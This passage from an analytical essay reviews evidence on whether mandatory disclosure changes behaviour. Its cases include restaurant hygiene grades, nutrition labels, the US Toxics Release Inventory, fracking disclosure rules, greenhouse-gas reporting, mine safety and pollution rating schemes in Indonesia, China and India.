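Inspectors do sometimes give easier marks. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten American jurisdictions and found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. A diner there could read, understand and care about the grade card and still learn almost nothing from it about which restaurant to choose.

New York, which began posting letter grades in 2010, had the opposite problem. Its grades varied, but a good score did little to predict how clean inspectors would find a restaurant later. Ho found no discernible fall in foodborne illness, and found that the city was diverting inspectors from more serious hazards to settle disputes over grades. But a later study, reported in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), found that infections fell after grading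 began. Given the Los Angeles case, that fall needs careful checking against other causes.

New York's diners took the letter grades seriously. In *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues followed more than 15,000 restaurants for 28 months. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and made closure less likely, while a C did the reverse, even after the researchers accounted for each restaurant's compliance with food safety rules. If Ho is right about the inspections, some restaurants were losing customers, and perhaps closing, because of an unlucky visit. *Fudging the Nudge* warns that such grades can create a "false sense of certainty".

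As in the market for fatty salad dressing, experience is unlikely to correct diners' mistaken beliefs. Between 2011 and 2016, the health department in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, received 3,280 complaints of food poisoning, and laboratory tests confirmed a link to a local restaurant in only 21 of them.

King County also ran the best test of whether grades improve health. Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias (2020), in *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design*, divided the county into four regions with similar histories of foodborne illness. From the start of 2017, the county introduced grading in one region at a time, in random order, so an event such as an egg scare would affect graded and ungraded regions alike. To avoid the faults of earlier schemes, the county rated each restaurant on its last four inspections instead of one, counted only serious violations and adjusted for differences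 in strictness between inspection areas.

Grading had no measurable effect on health. Reported illness was 0.15 cases per 10,000 people higher under grading, a 14 percent rise that could easily be due to chance, and hospital admissions hardly changed. Handan-Nader and Ho report that the trial had an 85 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in illness. The results do not rule out a fall in illness of up to about 7 percent. King County's placards use words such as "good" and "okay" instead of letters, so another design might do better.

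In the trial, a separate team of inspectors trained by the US Food and Drug Administration also observed restaurants for 18 months, without grading them or reporting to their owners. They saw no significant improvement in how restaurants handled food. Yet kitchens appeared to be getting cleaner in the county's official records. Over the same period, its regular inspectors recorded far fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a grade, but about as many of the minor ones that didn't. The most likely explanation is that inspectors became more reluctant to cite a violation once it could affect the restaurant's grade.

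More encouragingly, the placards may have helped the county detect food poisoning outbreaks, even if they did not improve what restaurants did. They carried a code that led to instructions for reporting food poisoning, and the county recorded more confirmed or probable outbreaks after grading began. But the numbers were small, and most of the increase came from the first region, where news coverage of the launch may have prompted people to report.

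### Calorie and nutrition labels

Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that nutrition labels seem relatively successful. They cite a study of salad dressing by the economist Alan Mathios. Makers of low-fat dressings had put the fat content on the bottle before American law required it in the 1990s, but other makers had not. When labels became compulsory, shoppers could tell the fatty dressings from the very fatty ones, and sales of the fattest fell. Voluntary disclosure had been incomplete, and the requirement supplied the missing information.

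Labels may not account for all of the shift away from fat, because tastes were already moving in that direction. People who cut down on one fatty food, such as red meat, also often eat more of another, such as dairy products, so a label can change what someone buys without changing their diet much.

Calorie labels change people's choices only a little, according to reviews that pool many studies. In a 2025 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health research, Natasha Clarke and colleagues found that labels reduced the energy in the food people selected by 1.8 percent on average, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. The estimated effect on what people ate was larger, about 35 calories, but less certain.

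Labels can also lead manufacturers to change their products. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues pooled 60 studies of various food labels in a 2019 meta-analysis and found that labelling cut people's calorie intake by 6.6 percent. Manufacturers reduced the salt in their products by 8.9 percent and artificial trans fat by 64.3 percent, but the salt result comes from only four studies and the trans fat result from only three. The review found no significant change in the calories, sugar or saturated fat in manufacturers' products.

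| | Change in what people choose or eat | Change in what manufacturers put in food |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 1.8 percent fewer selected (2025 review); 6.6 percent fewer consumed (2019 review) | No significant change |
| Artificial trans fat | No comparable estimate in these reviews | 64.3 percent less |
| Salt | No comparable estimate in these reviews | 8.9 percent less |

The largest effect in the table, the 64 percent drop in trans fat, reaches even shoppers who never read a label, much as the attentive-minority argument predicts. Manufacturers probably found trans fat easier to remove than sugar, because they could often replace it with another oil without customers noticing. But bans, lawsuits and bad publicity may explain some of the drop. American labels had to list trans fat from January 2006, and New York City voted to restrict it in restaurants that December.

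### A real alternative, at the moment of choice

Disclosure is most useful to people who have alternatives. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can usually eat nearby at a similar price, but a household that dislikes its water report has no other supplier. Choice can also be narrower than it looks. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of American used-car dealers, who had to disclose details such as a car's previous use, mileage and warranty. Poor buyers still paid more than richer ones. They may have learned more about the cars from the disclosures, but this didn't give them access to another dealer or a cheaper loan.

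People also need to see the information before they decide. San Francisco is an unusually clear test of this because its restaurants' hygiene scores were public all along. The city did not make restaurants post them, and the blog summary *Dai and Luca (2018) on Restaurant Hygiene Scores* (2020) notes that people don't usually visit the health department's website when they want to order food. The city then worked with Yelp, where many people choose restaurants, to put the scores on each restaurant's page. There were roughly 4,000 restaurants, according to the Manhattan Institute's *Restaurant Hygiene and Social Media*.

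Dai and Luca (2018), in *Digitizing Disclosure*, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut "purchase intentions" at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. They next tested an alert that appeared only on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene, and the published version (2020) reports that it strengthened the response. The study measured intentions on a website rather than actual meals, and it doesn't show that anyone avoided food poisoning. But the scores were already public, so the response came from putting them where people were choosing restaurants.

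Even a hygiene grade posted in a restaurant's window comes too late for someone who has booked a table and arranged to meet friends there. People who live beside a factory are usually in a worse position, because they see its emissions figures years after choosing their home, and moving costs far more than switching restaurants.

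## The Toxics Release Inventory: what it did and did not show

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of emissions from American factories, after the Bhopal accident. Supporters of environmental disclosure cite it more than any other scheme because the emissions that plants reported fell by more than 40 percent in roughly its first decade. Its success encouraged imitation, and Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, reports that about 35 states had expanded right-to-know laws of their own by 2004.

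According to Bui and Mayer's *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Congress had two aims for the 1986 law. The first was to tell firefighters, hospitals and police where chemicals were and how to deal with a leak. Bhopal, and the buried chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State, had shown that towns often didn't know what their local plants handled. Congress also hoped that publicity would reduce routine emissions of toxic chemicals, which federal rules had barely touched. Bui explains that the EPA had to set limits on these emissions based on health alone, regardless of cost. For chemicals that are dangerous in tiny amounts, that would have meant limits close to zero and very high costs, so the agency had set few limits.

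### What plants report

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and handles more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical that the plant makes or processes, and 10,000 pounds for one that it uses in some other way, for example as a cleaning solvent. Some chemicals have much lower thresholds. The threshold is 100 pounds for PFHxS-Na, one of the long-lasting synthetic chemicals known as PFAS, which the EPA added to the list in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Adds PFHxS-Na to Toxics Release Inventory* (2026).

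The plant files a separate form for each chemical by 1 July of the following year, stating how many pounds it released into the air, water and land. Since 1991 it has also had to report how much it recycled, treated or burned for energy. It may rely on reasonable estimates and doesn't have to install new monitors.

In 1988 more than 22,000 plants reported releasing nearly 5 billion pounds of toxic chemicals, according to *Expansion of the Toxics Release Inventory Program*. For 2023, the EPA counts 3.3 billion pounds from 21,669 plants. Comparing the two totals understates the fall, because the EPA added 286 chemicals in 1995 and seven industries in 1998, including metal mining, which accounts for much of today's total. The EPA therefore starts its own long-run comparison in 1998, and its *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports a 54 percent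 fall from that year to 2023. Bui and Mayer report a 43 percent fall between 1988 and 1999.

Some of the recent decline has little to do with publicity. Air emissions fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and coal- and oil-fired power stations account for 138 million pounds of that. Many coal plants closed in those years because gas had become cheaper. The dispute about disclosure mostly concerns the inventory's first decade.

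### Is the fall real?

The reporting thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, which can distort the totals. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 4,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,800 pounds and releases 3,700. Its emissions have fallen by 300 pounds, but because it no longer has to report, the inventory shows a fall of 4,000.

The economist Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline that Massachusetts plants reported in the 1990s. If the upper figure held for the whole country, the 43 percent national decline would shrink to about 26 percent. That would still be a large improvement, but smaller than the one politicians claimed.

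The reports are also unreliable. Bui describes the data as "riddled with errors". Some are only typing mistakes, but in other cases a plant's total is smaller than the sum of its emissions to air, water and land. Quality assurance did not begin until the 1996 reporting year, and the government's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Researchers often discard the 1987 figures.

In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the drops firms reported didn't always show up in the readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many kinds of data, about 30 percent of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9, and people who invent numbers tend not to reproduce this pattern. The figures for most of the twelve chemicals they examined fit the pattern, but those for lead and nitric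 acid, both heavily regulated, did not. That is a reason to distrust the totals for those two chemicals, though it doesn't show which plants misreported or by how much.

Oil refineries offer better evidence that some plants did become cleaner. Bui found that their reported toxic emissions to air fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1995, even though refineries were producing more. They were also using more of the main toxic ingredients she could track, so they hadn't simply switched to unlisted substitutes. Toxic emissions to water rose by more than half, but that increase was under 3 million pounds, while emissions to air fell by 42 million. The refineries reported the toxic figures themselves, but those figures moved closely with emissions of ordinary air pollutants, as one would expect if the plants were really changing how they ran.

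Pounds are a poor measure of harm. The inventory covers arsenic, mercury and dioxin along with milder substances such as acetone, and a total in pounds treats them all alike. A plant could greatly reduce its total by releasing less of a fairly mild substance that it emits in large amounts, while its most dangerous emissions stayed the same.

### No baseline

Even a perfectly accurate inventory couldn't show how much of the fall in emissions resulted from disclosure. Nobody systematically tracked toxic emissions in the United States before 1987, so reporting and disclosure began together, and it is unclear whether emissions were already falling or rising before then.

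There is also no obvious comparison group. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* points out that emissions data exist only for plants that have to report. Difference-in-differences needs data from before the rule and data for plants the rule did not cover, and the inventory has neither. Researchers who study fracking disclosure, by contrast, have independent measurements of water quality.

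Other policies were also pushing firms to cut emissions at the time. Under the federal 33/50 programme, firms volunteered to cut their emissions of certain listed chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Expanding the inventory didn't provide a baseline from before disclosure, since the first figure for a newly listed chemical is usually also the first one the public sees.

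Researchers have therefore looked for signs of pressure on plants at particular points in the action cycle. If publication alarmed investors or neighbours and plants then cleaned up, disclosure was probably part of the reason.

### Investors

The best-known evidence comes from the stock market. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, examined the day in June 1989 when the EPA first released the data. Firms that appeared in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day. Journalists were also more likely to write about firms with higher emissions.

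*Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998) found that chemical companies' shares also fell after the annual releases between 1990 and 1994. By then investors could see whether a company was improving relative to others. Konar and Cohen (1997) reported that the firms whose shares fell most on first publication later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. These findings look like a complete action cycle, with investors as the users.

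Such studies first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then compare its actual return on publication day with the return expected from the market's movement that day. The difference is the "abnormal return", and averaging it over many firms should cancel out unrelated movements in individual shares. Bui noticed that the earlier studies mistakenly treated each firm as a separate piece of evidence, although the EPA published every firm's data on the same day. Other news affecting polluting industries that day would have moved many of the shares together.

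The error can be large. If there are N firms, each with abnormal returns that have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard error of their average is:

σ × √[(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N]

Suppose 100 firms lose 0.5 percent on average and the standard deviation of each firm's return is 2 percent. If the firms' returns are uncorrelated, the standard error of the average is 0.2 percent, so the loss is 2.5 standard errors and looks convincing. A correlation of only 0.1 between firms raises the standard error to 0.66 percent, and the loss could then easily be chance.

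When Bui corrected for this, oil companies showed no significant loss around the publication dates. Her test covered only one industry, so it weakens the earlier results but does not overturn them. A one-day fall in polluters' stocks could explain the 1989 result on its own, but it is a less plausible explanation for the chemical industry's losses, which recurred over several years.

Khanna and colleagues found that stock market losses led chemical companies to release less on site but to send more waste elsewhere, with a negligible effect on the total they generated. The transfers may have helped the plants' neighbours, and waste sent to a proper treatment facility may do less harm. But a reader who looked only at on-site releases would have thought the companies had become much cleaner than they had.

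The record of privately owned plants is another reason to doubt that share prices drove most of the improvement. In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011) followed the chemicals that the EPA added in 1995, using reports from about 38,000 plants over the next six years. Plants owned by publicly traded companies had a worse record than those owned by private companies, which have no share price to protect. Dowell and Toffel suggest that private owners can more easily pay for improvements that don't bring quick profits.

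Their study compares plants that all had to disclose, so it can show which ones did better but not whether disclosure helped. In the 2011 draft, reported releases of the new chemicals rose in every group, so the better performers were those where releases rose more slowly. Dowell and Toffel summarise the later, published version in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory*. They report that plants did better if they were near their company's headquarters or near other plants it owned. Expertise may have been easier to share over short distances, or managers may have cared more about their reputation close to home. Large plants did worse than small ones, but only in places with few other establishments, where a big employer may find it easier to resist local pressure.

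### Neighbours

If people living near the plants, who had the most at stake, learned something alarming from the inventory, some should have wanted to move and buyers should have offered less for their homes. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts, using price indexes that track repeat sales of the same homes. They found no significant effect on prices when the first emissions figures came out or when emissions later fell. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a price rise of more than 0.5 percent even after an unusually large drop in emissions.

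It's unlikely that house prices failed to respond because people didn't know the data existed. Major newspapers ran more than 430 stories about the inventory between 1988 and 1995, and the *Los Angeles Times* printed the names and addresses of leading polluters. The Massachusetts results were the same in places where many people read newspapers. Residents might already have known which plants were dirty, but Bui and Mayer found that prices didn't respond to unexpected changes in reported releases either. They suspect that people couldn't make much of complex information about hazardous chemicals. A house buyer can't judge the risk of living near a plant from the number of pounds it releases.

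Bui and Mayer also found that emissions didn't fall faster in communities that seemed better able to organise against a polluter. This fits poorly with Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke's view that the 45 percent fall in emissions between 1988 and 1995 was due to a new kind of regulation, in which citizens and campaign groups use public data to put pressure on the worst polluters. Even a fall in house prices wouldn't necessarily have troubled a plant's managers because, as Bui and Mayer note, it would have made land cheaper if they wanted to expand.

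The Massachusetts study used average prices for whole ZIP codes, which could hide changes on the streets closest to a plant. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland studied the industries added in 1998, whose figures became public in 2000. They found that news coverage of those figures lowered house prices, but only within half a mile of plants reporting more than 100 tons of emissions. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, found that a plant's emissions got more press coverage when there were more newspapers nearby.

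### Governments

Ordinary regulation may explain more of the fall than investors or neighbours do. Refineries had long faced limits on pollutants such as sulphur dioxide and soot. Bui found that refineries which spent more on controlling these pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals, and that a plant's toxic air emissions depended on whether its county was under stricter air rules. She concluded that much of the reduction in toxic releases was a by-product of rules aimed at other pollutants.

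Disclosure may still have reduced pollution by giving governments data to act on. Refineries released less toxic pollution for their size in states that had set numerical targets for reducing the chemicals in the inventory. Such targets would have been hard to set, and harder to check, without the inventory. Bui thinks state and local governments' use of the data is the most likely way that disclosure led firms to clean up. Her evidence is only suggestive, because she recorded the states' policies as of 1999, after the reductions she was studying, and states that set targets may also have been stricter with polluters in other ways.

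O'Toole, Yu and colleagues give information a larger role in *Policy instruments for reducing toxic releases*. Comparing states while allowing for economic differences, they found that enforcement, direct regulation and states' programmes for publicising the inventory were all associated with lower releases. The information programmes seemed to matter most. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bui, who studied unusually heavily regulated refineries. But states that put more effort into publicity may also have voters or industries that would have led to cleaner plants anyway.

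The programmes O'Toole and colleagues studied did more than pass on the federal data, and that extra work may explain their results. In 2010 Hyunhoe Bae, Peter Wilcoxen and David Popp found that the health risk from toxic emissions fell more where states turned the raw data into usable analysis, and that releasing the raw data did little by itself. States chose whether to do this work, so the comparison has the same weakness as the others. Still, the finding fits the Massachusetts house prices, which didn't respond to raw figures in pounds, and Bui's idea that officials were the readers who mattered.

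### What the case supports

The inventory most clearly succeeded in informing governments. Before 1987 they had no systematic record of toxic emissions, and the inventory gave them one that, despite its errors, was good enough to support state targets. Plants probably became cleaner, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Publication was one of several causes, but the evidence does not show how much of the 43 percent fall it accounts for. The studies provide almost no evidence on whether the inventory made people trust industry more, or whether more trust was warranted.

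If processing the data matters as much as Bae and colleagues found, the inventory could lose much of its value even if facilities keep reporting. EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools* showed in November 2026 that the raw files for 2024 were online, but the agency's latest national analysis still covered 2023, and one of its main search tools was offline with no date for its return. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reports a similar change to a separate EPA dataset: the agency still publishes the emissions data but has stopped providing the cancer-risk estimates based on them, which communities had used for decades to hold polluters to account.

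## When public pressure makes polluters change

Fracking offers a better test of disclosure than the Toxics Release Inventory, which has no emissions figures from before publication began. American states introduced disclosure rules for drillers at different times, and public agencies had already been sampling nearby rivers for years.

### Fracking and salt in rivers

Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, extracts oil and gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into deep rock at high pressure. Some of the fluid comes back up, followed by very salty water from the rock. Spills, leaks and dumping can carry this wastewater into streams. A 2005 federal law exempted most fracking from the drinking-water rules on underground injection, so drillers did not have to disclose which chemicals they used.

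Eighteen US states introduced disclosure requirements for fracking between 2010 and 2015. For each new well, operators must report their name, the well's exact location, the dates of the work, the volume of water and the ingredients of the fluid, typically within 30 to 120 days. Most of these forms go to FracFocus, a public website. Operators can withhold the names of some chemicals as trade secrets. The rules don't limit pollution, and the forms omit the composition of the wastewater, which threatens streams more than the choice of chemicals does.

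Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, tested whether the rivers became cleaner anyway. They combined records of 154,324 wells in 16 states with 325,351 water readings from 2006 to 2019. Public agencies and other monitoring bodies supplied the readings, so drillers couldn't improve them by changing what they reported. The researchers tracked bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, which the study calls salts. All four are abundant in fracking wastewater and don't biodegrade.

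Their method was difference-in-differences, applied to watersheds, which are areas averaging 230 square miles that drain to a common point. In simplified form, the model is:

log(salt) = station + region and month + α × (fracked × after) + weather

The station term accounts for each monitoring site's usual salt level. The region-and-month term removes changes that affect the whole area at once, such as salt from winter roads. "Fracked × after" equals 1 only for readings taken in a watershed with fracking wells after the state's rule took effect. α measures how much more salt levels fell in fracked watersheds than in similar ones without fracking. For example, an α of −0.15 means a 14 percent fall, because e^−0.15 is about 0.86.

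Salt fell by 14 percent compared with other watersheds in the same state, and by 9 percent compared with closer ones in the same river sub-basin. The result for bromide alone was not statistically significant. The closer comparison probably understates the effect, because some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream and so become cleaner too. Using only higher-lying watersheds for comparison raised the estimate to about 17 percent.

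The staggered dates help rule out other causes. An improvement in drilling technology would have reached all the states at about the same time, but salt levels began to fall after each state's own rule took effect. They fell further in the second year and then stayed roughly constant. Before the rules, salt levels in fracked and unfracked watersheds had followed parallel trends. Neither local water quality nor public pressure explained when states adopted the rules, as they might have if states had been reacting to a bad spill or public anger. Some states also tightened their drilling or wastewater standards during these years, but accounting for those changes barely altered the estimate.

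Because states adopted the rules at different times, the usual model can also use early adopters as the comparison group for late ones. This distorts the estimate if the effect differs between states or grows over time. Bonetti and colleagues got similar results when their comparison group included only watersheds that no rule yet covered.

This finding passed its placebo tests, unlike the one on Los Angeles restaurants. Salt levels showed no significant change near conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. The researchers also found no consistent change in dissolved oxygen, faecal bacteria or phosphorus, which respond to farming and building.

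Salt levels in streams near a new well normally jump 91 to 180 days after drilling starts, when the well brings up large amounts of wastewater. After the disclosure rules took effect, that jump was 22 percent smaller. More than 90 percent of the overall improvement came from cleaner operation rather than less drilling. In the four states with suitable records, spills and similar incidents became about 6 percent less likely. States learn of many spills from the operators, so the spill figures are weaker evidence than the salt measurements.

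None of this shows that people became healthier. Earlier work by the same researchers found that salt levels near fracking wells were well below toxic limits, although small increases can harm life in streams.

### Newspapers, volunteers and protests

Bonetti and colleagues think the forms led operators to handle wastewater more carefully by drawing attention to drilling in general. Few residents can interpret a list of chemicals, and a salty stream rarely shows which operator is to blame. But journalists and campaigners could learn from the forms who was drilling where, and that toxic chemicals were involved. A spill could then add to demands for stricter rules or a ban, which would hurt every operator in the area.

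Events after the rules took effect fit this account. Local newspapers published more articles on the environmental effects of fracking and reported more protests, and anti-fracking groups reported more volunteers. None of these increases began before the rules, which makes it less likely that public anger caused both the rules and the cleaner water.

Salt levels also fell more where a local newspaper or environmental group existed before the rule, where press coverage and volunteering grew most after it, and where listed companies owned more of the wells. Improvements were bigger in states that gave operators less time to file. They also grew across the whole group of states as FracFocus became easier to use, for example when it began to release machine-readable data.

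This evidence is good but weaker than the evidence on salt. Newspapers were not assigned to towns at random, so towns with a newspaper and an active environmental group may also have more attentive officials. The protest count came from local newspapers, so more thorough reporting could have raised it even if there were no more protests.

Any better methods operators learned from one another's forms explain little of the improvement, because the salt comes from the rock whatever fluid goes down the well. Watersheds where operators made bigger changes to their chemicals didn't improve more than the rest.

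### Greenhouse gases

Greenhouse-gas emissions seem to have fallen after several disclosure rules, by amounts close to the fracking result, even though these rules should create less local pressure. A family can object to wastewater in its own stream, but carbon dioxide doesn't harm a plant's neighbors in particular, and each plant adds only slightly to the global problem.

Since 2013, companies incorporated in the United Kingdom and listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe. The emissions figures came from the EU carbon market, where outside verifiers checked them in the same way before and after the rule. The British companies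 cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, with no significant change in their profit margins.

The EU had already published these figures site by site. The British rule mainly saved readers the work of adding up the figures for a company's sites, and put the total in a document that shareholders receive. Downar and colleagues suggest that customers, employees and investors then put pressure on managers, but their main result doesn't show that any of these groups did. British power producers also paid an extra charge on emissions during this period, so the researchers had to separate its effect from that of disclosure.

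Since 2010, the American rule has required each facility that emits more than 25,000 tons a year to report its emissions to the EPA, which publishes the data. Power plants allow an unusually good comparison, because the government already collected emissions data for large and small ones. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) tracked coal, oil and gas plants from 2004 to 2018. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7 percent at plants covered by the rule relative to exempt ones. The fall was 10 percent at plants owned by listed companies, which suggests pressure from investors.

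But companies that owned both disclosing and exempt plants seem to have shifted some of their emissions to the exempt ones, where emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent. Yang and colleagues report in the later journal version that the reduction no longer holds for companies as a whole.

That doesn't necessarily mean total emissions stayed the same, because exempt plants are small by definition. If a covered plant emits 1 million tons a year and reduces that by 7 percent, the cut is 70,000 tons, more than two exempt plants could emit in a year without crossing the threshold. The 2021 draft measured companies by their average emission rates, and an average may not reflect such differences in size. The rise at exempt plants is still good evidence that managers cared about the published figures in particular. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also compared whole companies and found that those covered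 by the American rule reduced their emissions relative to the size of their business, but not in absolute terms.

In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared American factories in other industries with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing for years. American emissions fell by 7.9 percent after the first publication. Plants began measuring in 2010 and first reported to the EPA in 2011, but the public saw nothing until January 2012. Tomar found no significant fall while plants were measuring and reporting only to the regulator.

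He also looked for the source of the pressure, and found no strong sign that it came from investors, customers or the general public. When the EPA asked for comments on reporting emissions from burning fuel, the largest source, it received 766 letters. Most were from manufacturers who objected to the detail required, seven were from environmental advocates, and none were from investors.

Factory managers seem to have compared their plants with those of competitors. After publication, differences in emissions between plants in the same industry shrank by 20 to 31 percent. Plants that turned out to be dirtier than their peers later made larger cuts, and this pattern appeared only when Tomar ranked them by figures their managers could have seen at the time. Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings also cut more.

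Plants may have made some of these cuts to save money, since a rival that burns less fuel per ton of cement has lower costs. Fear of legislation seems to have mattered too, because the cuts were larger where a plant's senators favoured climate action. The plants calculated and certified their own emissions, so this evidence is less independent than the river readings. The comparison also covers only four years, but it suggests that disclosure can change conduct even when almost nobody outside the industry reads it.

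The American data may soon stop because the EPA proposed in September 2025 to end most of the reporting. The agency has not decided on the repeal, but it has postponed the deadline for the 2025 figures to March 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026).

Disclosure rules can achieve little when neither the public nor officials follow up, as happened in France. Since 2012, France has required companies with more than 500 employees to publish a carbon report. Bourveau, Garel and Romec (2024), in *Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, found that only 53 percent of 2,124 private companies covered by the rule filed even one report between 2014 and 2021, and that companies in the dirtiest industries were the least likely to file. The reports were published on a little-known agency's website. The original law set no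 fine for failing to report, and the fine added in 2015 was €1,500.

### Mine safety and drinking water

American mine owners have long had to report accidents and safety violations to a federal regulator, which publishes them on its website. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required owners registered with the stock market regulator to repeat this information in their financial reports. They must also quickly announce any order about an imminent danger. Like the British carbon rule, the law brought information that was already public to a new audience.

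Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines belonging to 151 registered owners with mines whose owners didn't have to file financial reports. According to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, safety citations per hour of inspection at the registered owners' mines fell by about 11 percent relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, as one would expect if the mines had started to operate more carefully.

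The pressure here most likely comes from investors. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, found that a company lost 0.39 percent of its value on average when it disclosed an imminent-danger order, or about $8 million for a company worth $2 billion. Mutual funds' holdings also suggested that investors had become more aware of safety. Apparently many fund managers had not looked up the same orders on the regulator's website, where they were already available.

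However, the listed companies may have had another reason to improve. Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. The mine belonged to a listed company, and other listed owners may have expected more scrutiny even without the new reports.

Drinking-water reports had a larger estimated effect, with much less sign of public pressure. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the larger systems, which had to mail the report to their customers, reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

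The later national study gives little support to the obvious explanation that suppliers feared angry customers once the bad news was delivered to their homes. Baker and colleagues did find that suppliers weren't reducing the more visible violations at the expense of less visible ones, so the improvement may have been real even if the public did little to bring it about.

### Ratings, complaints and experiments

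Indonesia began the PROPER scheme in 1995, when its environmental agency was too weak to enforce pollution limits in court. The agency rated each factory by colour. Gold and green meant that a factory did better than the law required, blue that it complied, red that it fell short, and black that it had made no effort or had caused serious damage. Newspaper readers could understand these colours more easily than American toxic release figures, which were hard to use without knowing some chemistry.

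The first round covered 187 factories. In June 1995 the government praised the five green ones by name, told the rest their colours privately, and gave them six months to improve before it published the list. Jorge García, Thomas Sterner and Shakeb Afsah compared factories inside and outside the scheme. They estimated in 2007 that the scheme reduced two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32 percent, and that factories with poor records responded most strongly.

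The government partly chose which factories entered the scheme, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized trial. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from public shame. Afsah, Allen Blackman and Damayanti Ratunanda surveyed factory managers in 2000 and concluded that the scheme worked largely by teaching managers about their own emissions and how to reduce them. This is similar to the best guess about how disclosure affected American water suppliers.

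A field experiment in China compared public and private complaints about polluters. The Chinese government requires thousands of large polluters to run continuous monitors and publishes the readings, so anyone can see when a plant exceeds its limit. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (2024), Mark Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned plants to different responses. When some plants exceeded their limits, volunteers complained publicly on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and tagged the local regulator. For others, volunteers contacted the regulator or the plant privately. A third group received no complaints from the experiment.

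Public complaints to the regulator cut later violations by about 60 percent and also reduced emissions, while private complaints had a much smaller effect. When the researchers added likes and shares to some of the public posts, regulators put more effort into those cases. Officials therefore seem to have responded to the size of the audience as well as to the facts. The researchers also varied how many plants in each area were targeted by complaints, and found that worse conduct at other plants didn't offset the gains.

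The readings were public for every plant in the experiment, including those with no complaints, so publication alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Plants changed their behaviour because somebody read the data, picked out a violation and publicly confronted an official who had power over the plant.

Researchers in the Indian state of Maharashtra designed a trial that could have settled the remaining question about PROPER. The state's pollution board rates large factories from one star for the dirtiest to five for the cleanest. *Clearing the air*, a project description from the International Growth Centre, describes a plan to give some randomly chosen plants their ratings in private and publish the ratings of others. If both groups improved equally, managers must have learned something useful about their own plants, whereas if only the second group improved, publicity must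 have been the cause.

The scheme began in June 2017, and nine years later no results seem to have appeared. J-PAL's *Increasing the Transparency of Environmental Regulation in India* describes a sample of 700 plants, about half of which had their emissions publicised on a website, in advertisements and at press briefings. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, still listed the results as forthcoming in June 2026. A 2024 project brief, Sudarshan, Greenstone and colleagues' *Strengthening Environmental Regulations Through Transparency*, gives no estimate of the effect either.

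Other states didn't wait for them. Odisha adopted star ratings for 136 heavily polluting factories in 2018, and Jharkhand followed in 2019. Restaurant grades had spread similarly, based on one result that later failed to hold up.

### What the successes share

These cases differ in who measured the outcome and in who most likely pushed the polluters to change.

| Disclosure | Who measured the outcome | Likeliest source of pressure |
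|---|---|---|
| Fracking wells | Public water monitors | Local press and campaigners, with the threat of stricter rules |
| British company emissions | Companies, with outside verifiers | Unclear; perhaps investors |
| American power plants | Plants, through government databases | Investors, though some emissions moved to exempt plants |
| Other American factories | The factories themselves | Competitors and possible legislation |
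| Mine safety | Federal inspectors, for citations | Investors |
| Drinking water | The suppliers | Little sign of outside pressure |
| PROPER | Factories and government inspectors | The public or the managers' own learning |
| Chinese complaints | Continuous monitors at the plants | Regulators, prompted by citizens |

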